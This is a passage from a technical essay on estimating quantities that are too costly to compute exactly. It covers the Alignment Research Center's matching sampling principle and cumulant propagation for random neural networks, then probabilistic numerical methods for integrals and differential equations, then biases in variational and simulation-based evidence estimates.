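Accurate estimates can be hard to compute. One of their test problems was to estimate the average product of several normally distributed quantities that may be correlated. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator for a small and simple collection of predictors is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a satisfiability problem. They conjecture that other kinds of accurate estimator are also infeasible for this problem. Approximate accuracy is achievable under some assumptions about the predictors, but they left the general case open. Accuracy may therefore require more computation than the bounded reasoners it is meant for can perform.

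### Matching a random sample

The Center's researchers have since adopted the more concrete goal of doing at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing. If we run a program on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an estimator can always achieve the same error by using the program's structure.

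More exactly, let $M_\theta$ be a program with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as a neural network. It takes two inputs, a context $c$ and a random input $x$. The principle holds that for every such family of programs there is an estimator, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ not much longer than $\theta$ itself, such that the estimator is "mechanistic", takes no longer than the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the program, and satisfies

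$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

An earlier formulation without contexts was trivial because the explanation could contain the average output and the estimator could copy it. With a random context, the explanation has to help answer a question picked at random from a large number, and a short explanation has no room for all the answers. The bound applies only on average over contexts, because a context could itself encode an arbitrary program. It would be unreasonable to expect good estimates for the worst contexts without an explanation of their structure.

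The word "mechanistic" still has no precise definition. Roughly, an estimator is mechanistic if it does not rely on the assumption that behaviour it has not examined resembles behaviour it has. It may choose at random which cases to examine, as in the Liouville example, so a ban on randomness would not capture the idea. The missing definition is a serious gap because ordinary sampling automatically meets the other two requirements, so the conjecture's entire content depends on what "mechanistic" means.

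The argument for the principle is that any deviation from a heuristic estimate must have a cause. Suppose gate-by-gate estimation gives a probability of 0.5 that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on a random input, but the true probability is 0.49. A sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because some gates share inputs, an estimator given an explanation of this can correct for it without running the circuit. If instead only the first ten bits matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, the estimator can use an explanation that identifies those bits and try every combination. If it has time for only 512, it can try those and assume that half of the rest give 1, which results in about a quarter of the squared error of 512 random samples.

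Mechanistic estimators cannot always do strictly better than sampling. With $N$ runs, sampling has a squared error proportional to $1/N$, so its total squared error over $N = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ grows without limit, as $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots$ does. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep this total finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up. They found estimators that do so for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random formula. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general conjecture.

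### Cumulants, layer by layer

The most detailed results so far concern neural networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of deep network. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, where $n$ is the width of the network. Each layer multiplies the list by an $n\times n$ table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each resulting number, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights, when the input numbers are independent and normally distributed.

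Their method, cumulant propagation, keeps a summary of how the numbers in each layer are distributed. Cumulants are the entries in the summary. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and those of higher orders measure how far the distribution is from a normal one. The method works as follows:

1. The summary of the inputs is known exactly. The means are 0, the variances are 1, and every other cumulant is 0.
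2. Multiplying by the weights $W$ changes the cumulants by a simple rule. Means $\mu$ become $W\mu$, and a table of covariances $\Sigma$ becomes $W\Sigma W^{\mathsf T}$. Higher orders use more copies of $W$.
3. The function that replaces negative numbers by zero has no such rule. The algorithm approximates it by a series of polynomials, cuts the series off, and calculates approximate cumulants for the result.
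4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then reads off the means at the output.

A tiny network shows why the covariances matter. Suppose two neurons in the first layer are exact copies, and both receive the same normal input with mean 0 and variance 1. Each replaces negative inputs with zero, so its output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. A neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other and replaces negative results with zero, so its output is always 0. An estimator that tracked only means and variances would treat the copies as independent, give their difference a variance of 0.68, and estimate an average output of 0.33. Including the covariance gives the difference a variance of 0 and the correct estimate of 0.

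Tracking all cumulants up to order $K$ gives a mean squared error of order $1/n^K$, so wider networks are easier to estimate. This accuracy depends on treating each neuron's variance specially. Covariances between different neurons are typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the terms the algorithm drops soon become negligible. But a neuron's variance does not shrink with width, and neither do the errors from cutting off its series. When Wu and colleagues removed this special treatment and a related adjustment, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

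Sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, because each run involves $n^2$ weights per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time of order

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which is faster by a factor of $n$. The theorem requires the permitted squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, to be at most of order $1/n^2$, though no smaller than some fixed power of $1/n$. For a width of 256, and ignoring constants, that is the accuracy of about 65,000 samples or better. For looser estimates they prove only that the method matches sampling. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions in place of the one that removes negatives.

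The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested the method on five random networks with a width of 256 and four hidden layers, using about 17 billion samples to establish the right answers. The method beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and at some budgets it reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the gain was about a thousandfold. With eight, the version that tracked cumulants up to order four did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The paper notes that the programs often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised them.

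The algorithm is weak on deep networks. The first phase of a public contest to improve on it used networks 32 layers deep and 256 wide. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance.

The method's advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. An event of probability well below $1/N$ will probably not occur in $N$ samples, and guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. In one test, the method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples, and its typical error was under 30% even for probabilities of about two in a million, a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

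### Trained networks and scrambled programs

Unlike a random network, a trained network has weights shaped by its task, so some specific high-order correlation may be crucial. An algorithm that keeps only low-order cumulants will drop it. The Alignment Research Center compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each small change to the weights during training, so that the estimator always has information about which correlations to track. Nobody has such an algorithm for networks in general.

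Wu and colleagues note that their general conjecture would imply that, given the training history of two chess-playing networks, we could estimate how often one would beat the other by reasoning about the rules and their strategies, without having them play. Research is still far from this. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest trained network his group more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and that the group has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432, without success.

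Reading a network's finished weights may not be enough to find its structure, even in principle. Most cryptographers believe that a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation can scramble a program without changing its outputs. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, no fast observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from, so structure that was obvious in the original may become impossible to find. The Alignment Research Center concludes that analysing weights scrambled in this way would be hopeless in the worst case, and plans instead to watch the network being trained and record the structure as it forms. Scientists cannot watch a law of nature form, but they usually have an easier problem, because the people who write theories down rarely try to hide how they work.

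### A likelihood without a run

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that its process would produce the data, which is the kind of number a heuristic estimator returns. This probability is usually tiny, so simulating the hypothesis and counting how often its output matches a thousand observed bits would take too many runs to be practical.

Hypothesis G, the pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed, shows how well heuristic estimation can work. Nobody knows which seeds fit the 1,000 observed bits. If we presume that the generator's output bits are independent, we estimate G's likelihood at $2^{-1000}$, the same as a fair coin's, so G's credence doesn't change. Suppose someone tries $10^{20}$ random seeds and none fits. A sampler would estimate the likelihood at zero and rule G out, but the heuristic estimate falls by less than one part in $10^{18}$, because almost all the seeds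 remain unchecked. If someone then supplies a seed that fits, the estimate rises to $1/2^{128}$, which is 872 bits above the fair coin's likelihood. The same rule gave $100/2^n$ for the hundred ones, and here it is exactly right.

Heuristic estimation works less well for C, the program that would take a thousand years to print its first digit. Because the estimator has no argument about C's output, it treats the unknown digits as coin tosses, whether or not they resemble them. C should therefore keep its odds against B, the fair coin, rather than against another rival, but only because no such argument is available.

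A missed correlation does more damage. Under hypothesis H, each observation is the output of the circuit with the shared input, run on fresh random bits. Under the rival hypothesis, each observation has a 0.3 chance of being a one. Suppose 25 of 100 observations are ones. If we use the correct probability for H, 0.25, the observations favor H by a factor of 1.9. If we use the estimate of 30/64, they favor the rival by a factor of about 14,000. On a log scale, H's deficit grows in proportion to the number of observations, because the same mistake enters each one. Newton's law lost credibility in the same way in 1747, when the first term of a series was used in place of the whole.

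We can limit the damage by reserving some credence for arguments nobody has found. Suppose we give the estimate of 30/64 a credence of 0.9 and spread the other 0.1 evenly over all possible frequencies of ones, averaging over the whole run of data as we did for J.

| Probability used for H | H against the rival after 100 observations | After 1,000, in the same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value, 0.25 | ahead by 0.9 bits | ahead by 8.9 bits |
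| Heuristic estimate, 30/64 | behind by 13.8 bits | behind by 138 bits |
| Estimate with 10% in reserve | behind by 5.6 bits | ahead by 0.7 bits |

The reserve lets H recover from a mistaken estimate, but it conflicts with the requirement that a hypothesis get no credit for predictions nobody has derived from it. The reserve's predictions come from the observed frequencies, not from the circuit, so any other uncomputed hypothesis with the same reserve would gain just as much. A smaller reserve gives less undeserved credit, but a true hypothesis then takes longer to recover. The estimator doesn't help set the reserve's size, because its probabilities leave out the chance of a missed argument. For calculations that proceed by successive approximation, like Clairaut's, one can try to work out the margin of error from the calculation itself.

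## Probabilistic numerics: error bars for unfinished calculations

Numerical analysts have long estimated such margins, but usually in a form that Bayes' rule cannot use. A typical theorem gives the rate at which the error shrinks as a calculation gets finer, but leaves a constant unknown. Programs also estimate their own errors as they run, mainly to decide when to stop. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015), in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, argue that an algorithm should instead return a probability distribution over the exact answer, and they call such algorithms probabilistic numerical methods. The distribution can go directly into a likelihood or the next calculation.

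One of their examples is the function $\exp(-\sin^2(3x)-x^2)$. A computer can find its value at any $x$ in nanoseconds, but there is no simple formula for its integral from −3 to 3. An exact answer would in principle take infinitely many values, so the program has to infer the integral from the values it has. The function is not random, so the probabilities express only what the program has not computed, as they did for the remote digit of pi. The published version, *Probabilistic numerics and uncertainty in computations*, gives a general recipe that needs a prior over the unknown answer, a likelihood linking that answer to numbers the program can compute, and a rule for choosing what to compute next.

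### An integral from eleven values

Suppose we want the integral from 0 to 1 of a function $f$ with $f(0)=0$. A simple prior over functions is Brownian motion, in which the change in $f$ over an interval of length $\ell$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $\ell$, and changes over separate intervals are independent. We divide the range into ten intervals of width $h=0.1$ and compute $f$ at both ends of each.

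Between two neighbouring points, the average of all the paths that fit the computed values is a straight line. Adding up the areas under these lines gives the trapezoid rule, one of the oldest methods of numerical integration. The paths also wander above and below each line, which adds a variance of $h^3/12$ to the area of each interval. The standard deviation of the whole integral is therefore

$$\sqrt{10\times\frac{0.1^3}{12}}\approx0.029.$$

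Hennig and colleagues derive the trapezoid rule in this way from a closely related prior. The general approach is called Bayesian quadrature.

This error bar does not depend on the computed values of $f$, so it is 0.029 for every function on this grid. For $f(x)=x^2$, the trapezoid rule gives 0.335 instead of 1/3, an error of 0.0017, so the error bar is about 17 times the actual error. Estimating the scale of the Brownian motion from how much $f$ changes between neighbouring points lowers the error bar to 0.011, which is still six times the actual error. With 100 intervals, the ratio rises to 20. The function is much smoother than Brownian motion, so the error shrinks faster than the prior implies.

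Hennig and colleagues found the same mismatch for their own function. A prior that assumes very smooth functions gave estimates that improved much faster and error bars that tracked the real error better. But when they integrated a jagged function drawn from the first prior, the smooth prior's error bars were much too narrow. Many priors lead to the trapezoid rule but give different error bars, so the rule's good record doesn't settle which error bar to attach to it.

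### Solving an equation one step at a time

Newton's law gives the Moon's acceleration, so predicting its position requires solving a differential equation. Such an equation specifies how fast an unknown quantity $u$ changes, given its current value. Solvers usually move forward in small steps, and each step introduces an error.

*Bayesian Solution Uncertainty Quantification for Differential Equations* (Chkrebtii, Campbell and colleagues, 2013) puts a joint prior on the solution and its rate of change, then uses the equation to update it. For example, the method can be applied to $du/dt=u$ with $u(0)=1$, using a step of 0.1. The exact solution is $e^t$.

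1. The equation gives the initial rate of change exactly, since $u(0)=1$ means a rate of 1. Suppose the prior lets the rate wander from there as a Brownian motion.
2. The predicted value of $u(0.1)$ is then 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.018.
3. The solver draws a value from this prediction, say 1.11, and puts it into the equation, which returns a rate of 1.11. The predicted rate was 1.
4. The returned rate would be exactly right only if the drawn value were, so the solver treats it as a noisy measurement of the true rate. With a noise variance that Chkrebtii and colleagues suggest, the estimate of $u(0.1)$ rises to 1.103, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The exact value is 1.105.
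5. The solver repeats steps 2 to 4 to the end of the time range, and then repeats the whole run with new draws.

Other solvers, called Gaussian ODE filters, evaluate the equation at the current best estimate instead of a random draw. *Convergence rates of Gaussian ODE filters* likewise treats these evaluations as data from which to estimate the solution.

Cockayne (2016), in *Comments on "Bayesian Solution Uncertainty Quantification for Differential Equations"*, doubts that Chkrebtii's method gives a fully Bayesian result. He compares it to filtering, in which each estimate uses only the information gathered so far. A full posterior would also use later evaluations to revise earlier estimates. Conrad, Girolami and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical analysis of differential equations*, object that the variance in such methods is fixed in advance regardless of the problem, which was also true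 of the 0.029.

Their alternative is to take an ordinary solver and add a small random disturbance after each step:

$$U_{k+1}=\Psi_h(U_k)+\xi_k.$$

Here $\Psi_h$ is the ordinary step of size $h$, and $\xi_k$ is drawn anew at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0. The variance of $\xi_k$ shrinks with $h$ just fast enough to preserve the solver's usual rate of convergence. The solver is run many times, and the spread of the solutions is the error bar. On the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic model of convection, the solutions agree at first and later scatter, whereas a single ordinary run does not clearly show when its solution has become too inaccurate to use.

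*Prob-GParareal* (Gattiglio, Grigoryeva and Tamborrino, 2025) compares the two families. Filters can run in time proportional to the number of steps, but they represent chaotic systems poorly. Solvers with random disturbances can represent more complicated uncertainty, but they need many runs.

### An observation of 10.0 and a prediction of 9.5

To see how an error bar helps a true hypothesis, suppose an instrument reads 10.0, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1. The hypothesis's equation takes a lot of computation to solve, so we use a coarse solver, which returns 9.5 with a numerical error of standard deviation 0.5.

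Someone who treats 9.5 as the exact prediction sees a miss of five standard deviations. Compared with a perfect match, the log likelihood falls by $0.5^2/(2\times0.1^2)=12.5$ nats, a factor of about 270,000. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the variance of the reading around 9.5 is $0.01+0.25=0.26$. The loss is then

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.26}{0.01}+\frac{0.5^2}{2\times0.26}\approx1.63+0.48=2.11\text{ nats},$$

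a factor of about eight. The first term is the cost of making a vaguer prediction, and the second is the cost of the miss.

Adding the variances is common practice. *Bayesian Inference of Discretization Error Means in ODEs via Ensemble Kalman Filtering* (Toyota and Miyatake, 2026) uses a likelihood of this form. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) describes an older version in which engineers run a coarse and a fine solver on the same test problems and measure how much the results differ. The comparison can also reveal a bias. If the coarse solver's results were 0.4 too low on average, with a spread of 0.2, correcting for that would cut the loss to 0.9 nats.

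Repeated readings need more care. If the instrument gives 10.0 ten times in a row, the noise is new each time, but we compare all ten readings with the same faulty prediction.

| Treatment of the solver's error | Loss after one reading | After ten readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 12.5 nats | 125 nats |
| Counted as new for each reading | 2.1 nats | 21 nats |
| Counted once and shared | 2.1 nats | 3.3 nats |

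The calculation in the middle row repeats the mistake of multiplying J's chances as if each digit depended on a different fact about pi. Conrad and colleagues avoid this by computing the likelihood of all the data under each complete random solution, then averaging those likelihoods.

### Parameters inferred with coarse solvers

Conrad and colleagues tested this on the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a simplified model of a nerve cell that fires repeatedly. They generated data with an accurate solver, recording both variables at 40 time points with a little noise. They tried to recover the model's three parameters from these data using Euler's method, the simplest solver, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. They used five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.1.

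With the ordinary solver, every step size gave a narrow posterior, and the five posteriors hardly overlapped. At most one of them could have been right, and their widths did not indicate which. With random disturbances, the posteriors agreed much better and became narrower as the steps got smaller. But the disturbances did not remove the bias, because the estimate of one parameter was as far off as before and the most probable value of another became less accurate.

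They also give an example simple enough to work by hand. Suppose $du/dt=u$, and we want to infer the starting value, which is really 1, from one reading at time 10 with noise of 0.1. The exact solution multiplies the starting value by 22,026, but Euler's method with steps of 0.1 multiplies it by only 13,781. With a weak prior, the inferred starting value is 1.60, with a standard deviation of 0.000007. A reading at time 20 gives 2.55 with an even smaller standard deviation. Adding random disturbances of unit scale to Euler's method keeps the standard deviation near 0.07 however late the reading. This is a great improvement, but the estimate at time 10 is still almost nine standard deviations from the truth, and the gap grows with later readings. Euler's method errs in the same direction at every step here, and independent disturbances with mean 0 cannot represent that.

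Chkrebtii and colleagues ran a similar test on the equation for heat spreading along a rod. They simulated data with a conductivity of 1 and then inferred the conductivity on several grids. On a coarse grid, the posterior from the ordinary solver put almost no probability on the true value. The posterior from their probabilistic solver on the same grid was wider and centred roughly on 1.

Chkrebtii and colleagues also applied the method to real measurements of a reaction pathway through which a hormone switches on genes. Earlier researchers had concluded that the standard model was too rigid to fit the data, but some had used crude approximations to its equations, so the poor fit could have come from numerical error rather than from the model. With the solver's uncertainty included, the model fitted the data more flexibly, apart from a few outliers. The inferred reaction rates depended strongly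 on the solver's settings. Chkrebtii and colleagues still think the remaining misfit may mean that the model needs refining, and this conclusion is fairer than the earlier one because it accounts for the solver's uncertainty.

### Data that nobody has had time to process

A calculation can also be unfinished because there is too much data. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal; Brownian motion is one example. Finding its exact posterior from $n$ data points means solving $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns, which by standard methods takes on the order of $n^3$ steps, or $10^{18}$ for a million points.

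Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, stop the calculation early and keep account of what is missing. Their method starts with a prior over the solution of the linear equations. Each step computes one weighted sum of the remaining errors and updates the prior on it. After $i$ steps, the variance of the function at a point $x$ is

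$$\underbrace{k(x,x)-\mathbf k^{\mathsf T}\hat K^{-1}\mathbf k}_{\text{mathematical}}+\underbrace{\mathbf k^{\mathsf T}(\hat K^{-1}-C_i)\mathbf k}_{\text{computational}}=k(x,x)-\mathbf k^{\mathsf T}C_i\,\mathbf k.$$

Here $k(x,x)$ is the prior variance, $\mathbf k$ lists the prior covariances between $f(x)$ and the function's values at the data points, $\hat K$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of covariances among the data, and $C_i$ is the current approximation to its inverse. The mathematical part is the uncertainty that would remain after a complete calculation. Both parts contain $\hat K^{-1}$, which takes too much computation to find, but the terms containing it cancel when we add the two parts. A program can therefore find its total uncertainty with little computation, without calculating how much of that uncertainty more computation would remove.

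The result is the same as an exact posterior based on only $i$ weighted sums of the data. Suppose we have 100 readings of a constant, and the prior and the noise both have variance 1. If we process ten readings one at a time, the posterior variance is 1/11, or 0.091, as if the other 90 did not exist. The full calculation would give 1/101, or 0.010, so 0.081 of the variance comes from leaving the calculation unfinished. If the first step instead processes the sum of all 100 readings, the variance falls to 1/101 in that one step. Data left out of the calculation count neither for nor against a hypothesis about the constant, much as skipped rounds did not affect a sleeping specialist.

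Many faster approximations replace the data with a small set of representative points, and they can understate the uncertainty between those points. Wenger and colleagues' combined variance is never smaller than the exact posterior variance. They also prove that it bounds the worst squared error of the estimate, relative to the size of the true function. The prior defines how that size is measured, so the guarantee depends on how well the prior is chosen. The method takes on the order of $n^2$ operations per step and reaches the exact answer after at most $n$ steps.

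*Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) reduces the total computation to an amount proportional to $n$ by restricting which data each weighted sum may include, and it learns the best weights during training. This made it possible to fit 1.8 million data points in a few hours on a single graphics processor. Fifen, Karambal and Hennig (2026), in *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra*, extend the idea to the inverse of a whole matrix, which is needed for a normal approximation to the posterior over a neural network's weights. Standard shortcuts assign zero variance to every direction they have not explored, so the approximation has the least uncertainty where nothing was computed. Fifen and colleagues estimate the missing variance instead. On an image classifier small enough to check (11,878 weights), their predictions matched those from the full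 matrix in accuracy and calibration, within the margin of error.

### Checking the error bars

Users of Conrad's method can freely choose the size of the random disturbances. Conrad, Girolami and colleagues (2015) show in *Probability Measures for Numerical Solutions of Differential Equations*, an earlier version of the work, that changing this size can produce any apparent degree of certainty, including high confidence in a wrong solution. They address this by matching the disturbances to a conventional error estimate, such as the difference between solutions with steps of $h$ and $2h$.

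This rule would have worked fairly well for the Moon. With the change made by the latest term as the error bar, the first two terms of the series give a period of 10.5 ± 7.3 years for the apogee, and the first three give 9.2 ± 1.3 years. Both ranges include the observed value. But the rule needs at least two approximations, and in 1747 Clairaut had only one.

A more systematic check is to draw many problems from a solver's own prior and see where the true answers fall in the distributions it returns. If the solver is calibrated, a tenth of the true answers fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on. *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (2020) applied this test to several probabilistic solvers for differential equations, using 100 draws. The test emphatically rejected calibration in every case except for one of two variables with one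 solver. Some of the solvers failed because they were overconfident.

In a weaker test, we draw a problem from the prior, run the solver, and draw one answer from its output. Over many repetitions, these answers should be distributed like the prior. *Probabilistic Iterative Methods for Linear Systems* (2020) uses this version because the stronger one is hard to define when the distributions are not normal. Neither test is enough, since a solver that did no calculation and always returned its prior would pass both. A solver that passes on problems drawn from its prior may also fail on real ones, as the smooth prior did on the jagged function.

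Results for particular systems can be more encouraging. Gattiglio and colleagues' method learns how a fast, crude solver differs from a slow, accurate one by comparing them on short stretches of the solution. In their experiments, which included chaotic systems, the method's error bars remained well calibrated when it was stopped early.

In *Bernstein-von Mises Theorems for Bayesian Probabilistic Numerics*, Gaudlitz and Wang (2026) write that the calibration of the full posterior had been largely an open question for the kind of solver they study. A Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which a posterior approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate. They prove one for the posterior over the solution, with a width proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ evaluations of the equation. Under a further condition, the error of the posterior mean has the same limiting distribution,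 so a region with 95% of the posterior probability should contain the true solution about 95% of the time.

The theorems require all of the following:

- The evaluations are at random points and include independent, normally distributed noise.
- The prior is a normal distribution over a finite set of basis functions, and the set grows with $N$ at a suitable rate.
- The true solution is smooth enough.
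- The equation is stable, in the sense that two functions that nearly satisfy it in the same way must be close to each other.

For an equation with second derivatives, the theorems bound the error at every point in one dimension, but only an average of the error over the region in two or three dimensions.

Gaudlitz and Wang verify the conditions for four classes of equation, but the noise requirement excludes much of ordinary numerical work. When a solver evaluates an equation exactly at points on a regular grid, the only uncertainty is about what happens between those points, as in the trapezoid example. The theorems do not apply to that kind of uncertainty. They also do not establish how large $N$ must be for the limit to be a good approximation.

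### Power to reject a false hypothesis

Wide error bars weaken the evidence against false hypotheses as well as true ones. Suppose a true hypothesis implies 10.0, a false one implies 9.5, and the instrument keeps reading 10.0 with noise of 0.1. For simplicity, suppose also that the solver happens to return the right value for both. The table shows the evidence against the false hypothesis for different solver errors, when each hypothesis has one solver error shared by all its readings.

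| Standard deviation of the solver's error | Evidence from one reading | Limit with endless readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 nats | 0.5 nats |
| 0.25 | 1.7 nats | 2 nats |
| 0.1 | 6.3 nats | 12.5 nats |
| 0 | 12.5 nats | none |

With the coarsest solver, the odds never shift by more than a factor of 1.65, however many readings we take. More computing would raise that limit. Conrad and colleagues point out that a solver too coarse to follow the equation at all gives the same vague output for every parameter value, so the posterior equals the prior. That is the right result when nobody has derived a usable prediction. C's program is in this position until it prints its first digit, because its unfinished run provides no approximation to improve.

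A true hypothesis still loses some support for being hard to compute. Even if the coarse solver had returned exactly 10.0, its error bar would have put the hypothesis 1.6 nats behind a rival that predicted 10.0 with no numerical error. This seems fair, since the rival made the sharper prediction. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the error bar's width.

A more serious problem arises when people estimate the numerical error from the same observations they use to test the hypothesis. Toyota and Miyatake estimate the size and direction of a solver's error from data. This is useful when the equation is known to be right, but otherwise a failure of the theory can be mistaken for numerical error. Smyl warns that data often cannot separate numerical error from error in the model itself. Anyone who used the method to defend a theory would be following Euler's advice about Jupiter and Saturn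 by always doubting the calculation before the theory.

A safer approach is to estimate the numerical error from the calculation alone, for example by halving the step, and then check whether the misfit shrinks along with the error bar. The misfit for the Moon's apogee did shrink, but Mercury's misfit of 43 arcseconds a century remained after astronomers had reduced the numerical error to far less than that.

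## How approximate inference comes to reject a true model

A likelihood can be hard to compute even for someone who can solve every equation exactly. Many hypotheses contain hidden variables, such as a ship's true position when only noisy readings of it are available. The marginal likelihood of such a hypothesis, also called the evidence, is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over all its hidden variables and unknown parameters. With many hidden variables, this average has too many terms to compute, so people approximate it. Two of the most common approximations usually underestimate it, most of all for hypotheses that are hard to approximate.

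### A gap that differs between hypotheses

Variational inference replaces the true posterior over the hidden variables, $p(z\mid D)$, with the best member $q(z)$ of some simpler family. Since $p(D,z)=p(D)\,p(z\mid D)$, every value of $z$ satisfies

$$\ln p(D)=\ln\frac{p(D,z)}{q(z)}+\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z\mid D)}.$$

The left side doesn't depend on $z$, so averaging over $q$ leaves it unchanged:

$$\ln p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\ln\frac{p(D,z)}{q(z)}\Big]}_{\text{bound}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z\mid D)}\Big]}_{\text{gap}}.$$

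The gap between the log evidence and its lower bound is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, which is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals that posterior. A program can usually compute the bound but not the gap, so people compare hypotheses by their bounds. If two models have equal evidence, the data favour neither, but if their gaps are 0.5 and 5.5 nats, the first appears to be ahead by 5 nats, a factor of about 148.

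A time series shows how this can defeat a true hypothesis. Suppose a hidden quantity drifts from day to day, and each day we get a reading with noise as large as the quantity's own typical variation. Under the "slow" hypothesis, the quantity keeps 90% of yesterday's value and adds a random change. Under the "fast" hypothesis it keeps 50%, with larger random changes, so that its overall variance is the same. The simplest approximation, called mean-field, treats the hidden values on different days as independent. All the distributions here are normal, so the gap is

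$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{\prod_t\Lambda_{tt}}{\det\Lambda},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the inverse of the posterior covariance matrix. For 100 days this gives 16.6 nats for the slow hypothesis and 3.4 for the fast one. If the slow hypothesis is true, 100 readings favour it by about 6 nats on average. But its bound loses 13 nats more than its rival's, so the fast hypothesis appears to be ahead by 7 nats, a factor of more than a thousand. Both the evidence and the gaps grow in proportion to the number of days, so more data only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

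Turner and Sahani (2011) studied this kind of bias in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*. Variational expectation maximisation alternates between improving $q$ and adjusting the model's parameters to raise the bound. They showed analytically that it finds systematically wrong parameters in simple time-series models, because it favours values where the gap is small. They also found that the approximation fails to carry uncertainty from one time to the next, and that the uncertainty may look smallest where the approximation is worst. The same happens with the drifting quantity. Under the slow hypothesis, the mean-field variance for a typical day is 0.10 and the true variance is 0.22. If the quantity kept 99% of its value each day, the mean-field variance would fall to 0.01 and the true variance to 0.07.

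One remedy is to let $q$ include some of the correlations, though this does not always help. Cheema, in *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models*, proves that it is necessary in one class of models to avoid an excessive bias in the estimated size of the random changes. But Turner and Sahani found that a simpler approximation sometimes gives less biased parameters than a more elaborate one. This is possible because the gap distorts a comparison only when it differs between hypotheses, so a large gap that is the same for all of them does no harm.

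A lower bound can only underestimate the evidence for a hypothesis. If the bound for one hypothesis is higher than the exact evidence for another, the first certainly has higher evidence. If the bound is lower, either hypothesis could have higher evidence, and a reasoner who treats the comparison as settled can reject a true model.

### The logarithm of a noisy estimate

The other common method is simulation. We draw $N$ sets of hidden values from the hypothesis, calculate the probability of the data given each set, and average the results. This estimate $\hat L$ is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true likelihood $L$. But its logarithm is too low on average, because a logarithm falls further for an underestimate than it rises for an equally large overestimate.

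Suppose $\ln\hat L$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The average of $\hat L$ is then $e^{\mu+s^2/2}$. Since this must equal $L$,

$$\mu=\ln L-\frac{s^2}{2}.$$

When $s=2$, the shortfall is 2 nats, so a typical estimate is about a seventh of the true likelihood. Only about 16% of estimates are too high, but some of those are high enough to bring the average up to $L$.

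The shortfall also accumulates. If we estimate the likelihood of each of 1,000 observations separately, with an independent error of standard deviation 0.1 in each logarithm, the variances add up to 10 and the total shortfall is 5 nats. A rival with no hidden variables has no shortfall. When the errors are close to normal, we can estimate $s^2$ by repeating the simulation and add back half of it. This fails when the likelihood comes mainly from rare simulations. If only one set of hidden values in a thousand explains the data, a hundred simulations will all miss it about 90% of the time, and the estimated likelihood is then zero.

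### Keeping a lucky estimate

Averaging over these errors correctly doesn't require knowing how large they are. The pseudo-marginal method, which Andrieu and Roberts (2009), in *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations*, developed from an idea that Beaumont had published in genetics, gets the exact posterior from noisy likelihoods. It modifies the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard program that wanders among hypotheses or parameter values and spends time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. In the simplest case, where a move and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the steps are:

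1. Start at a value $\theta$ with prior $p(\theta)$ and an estimated likelihood $\hat L$.
2. Propose another value $\theta^*$, and run new simulations to get its estimate $\hat L^*$.
3. Calculate the ratio $r=\hat L^*p(\theta^*)/\hat L\,p(\theta)$.
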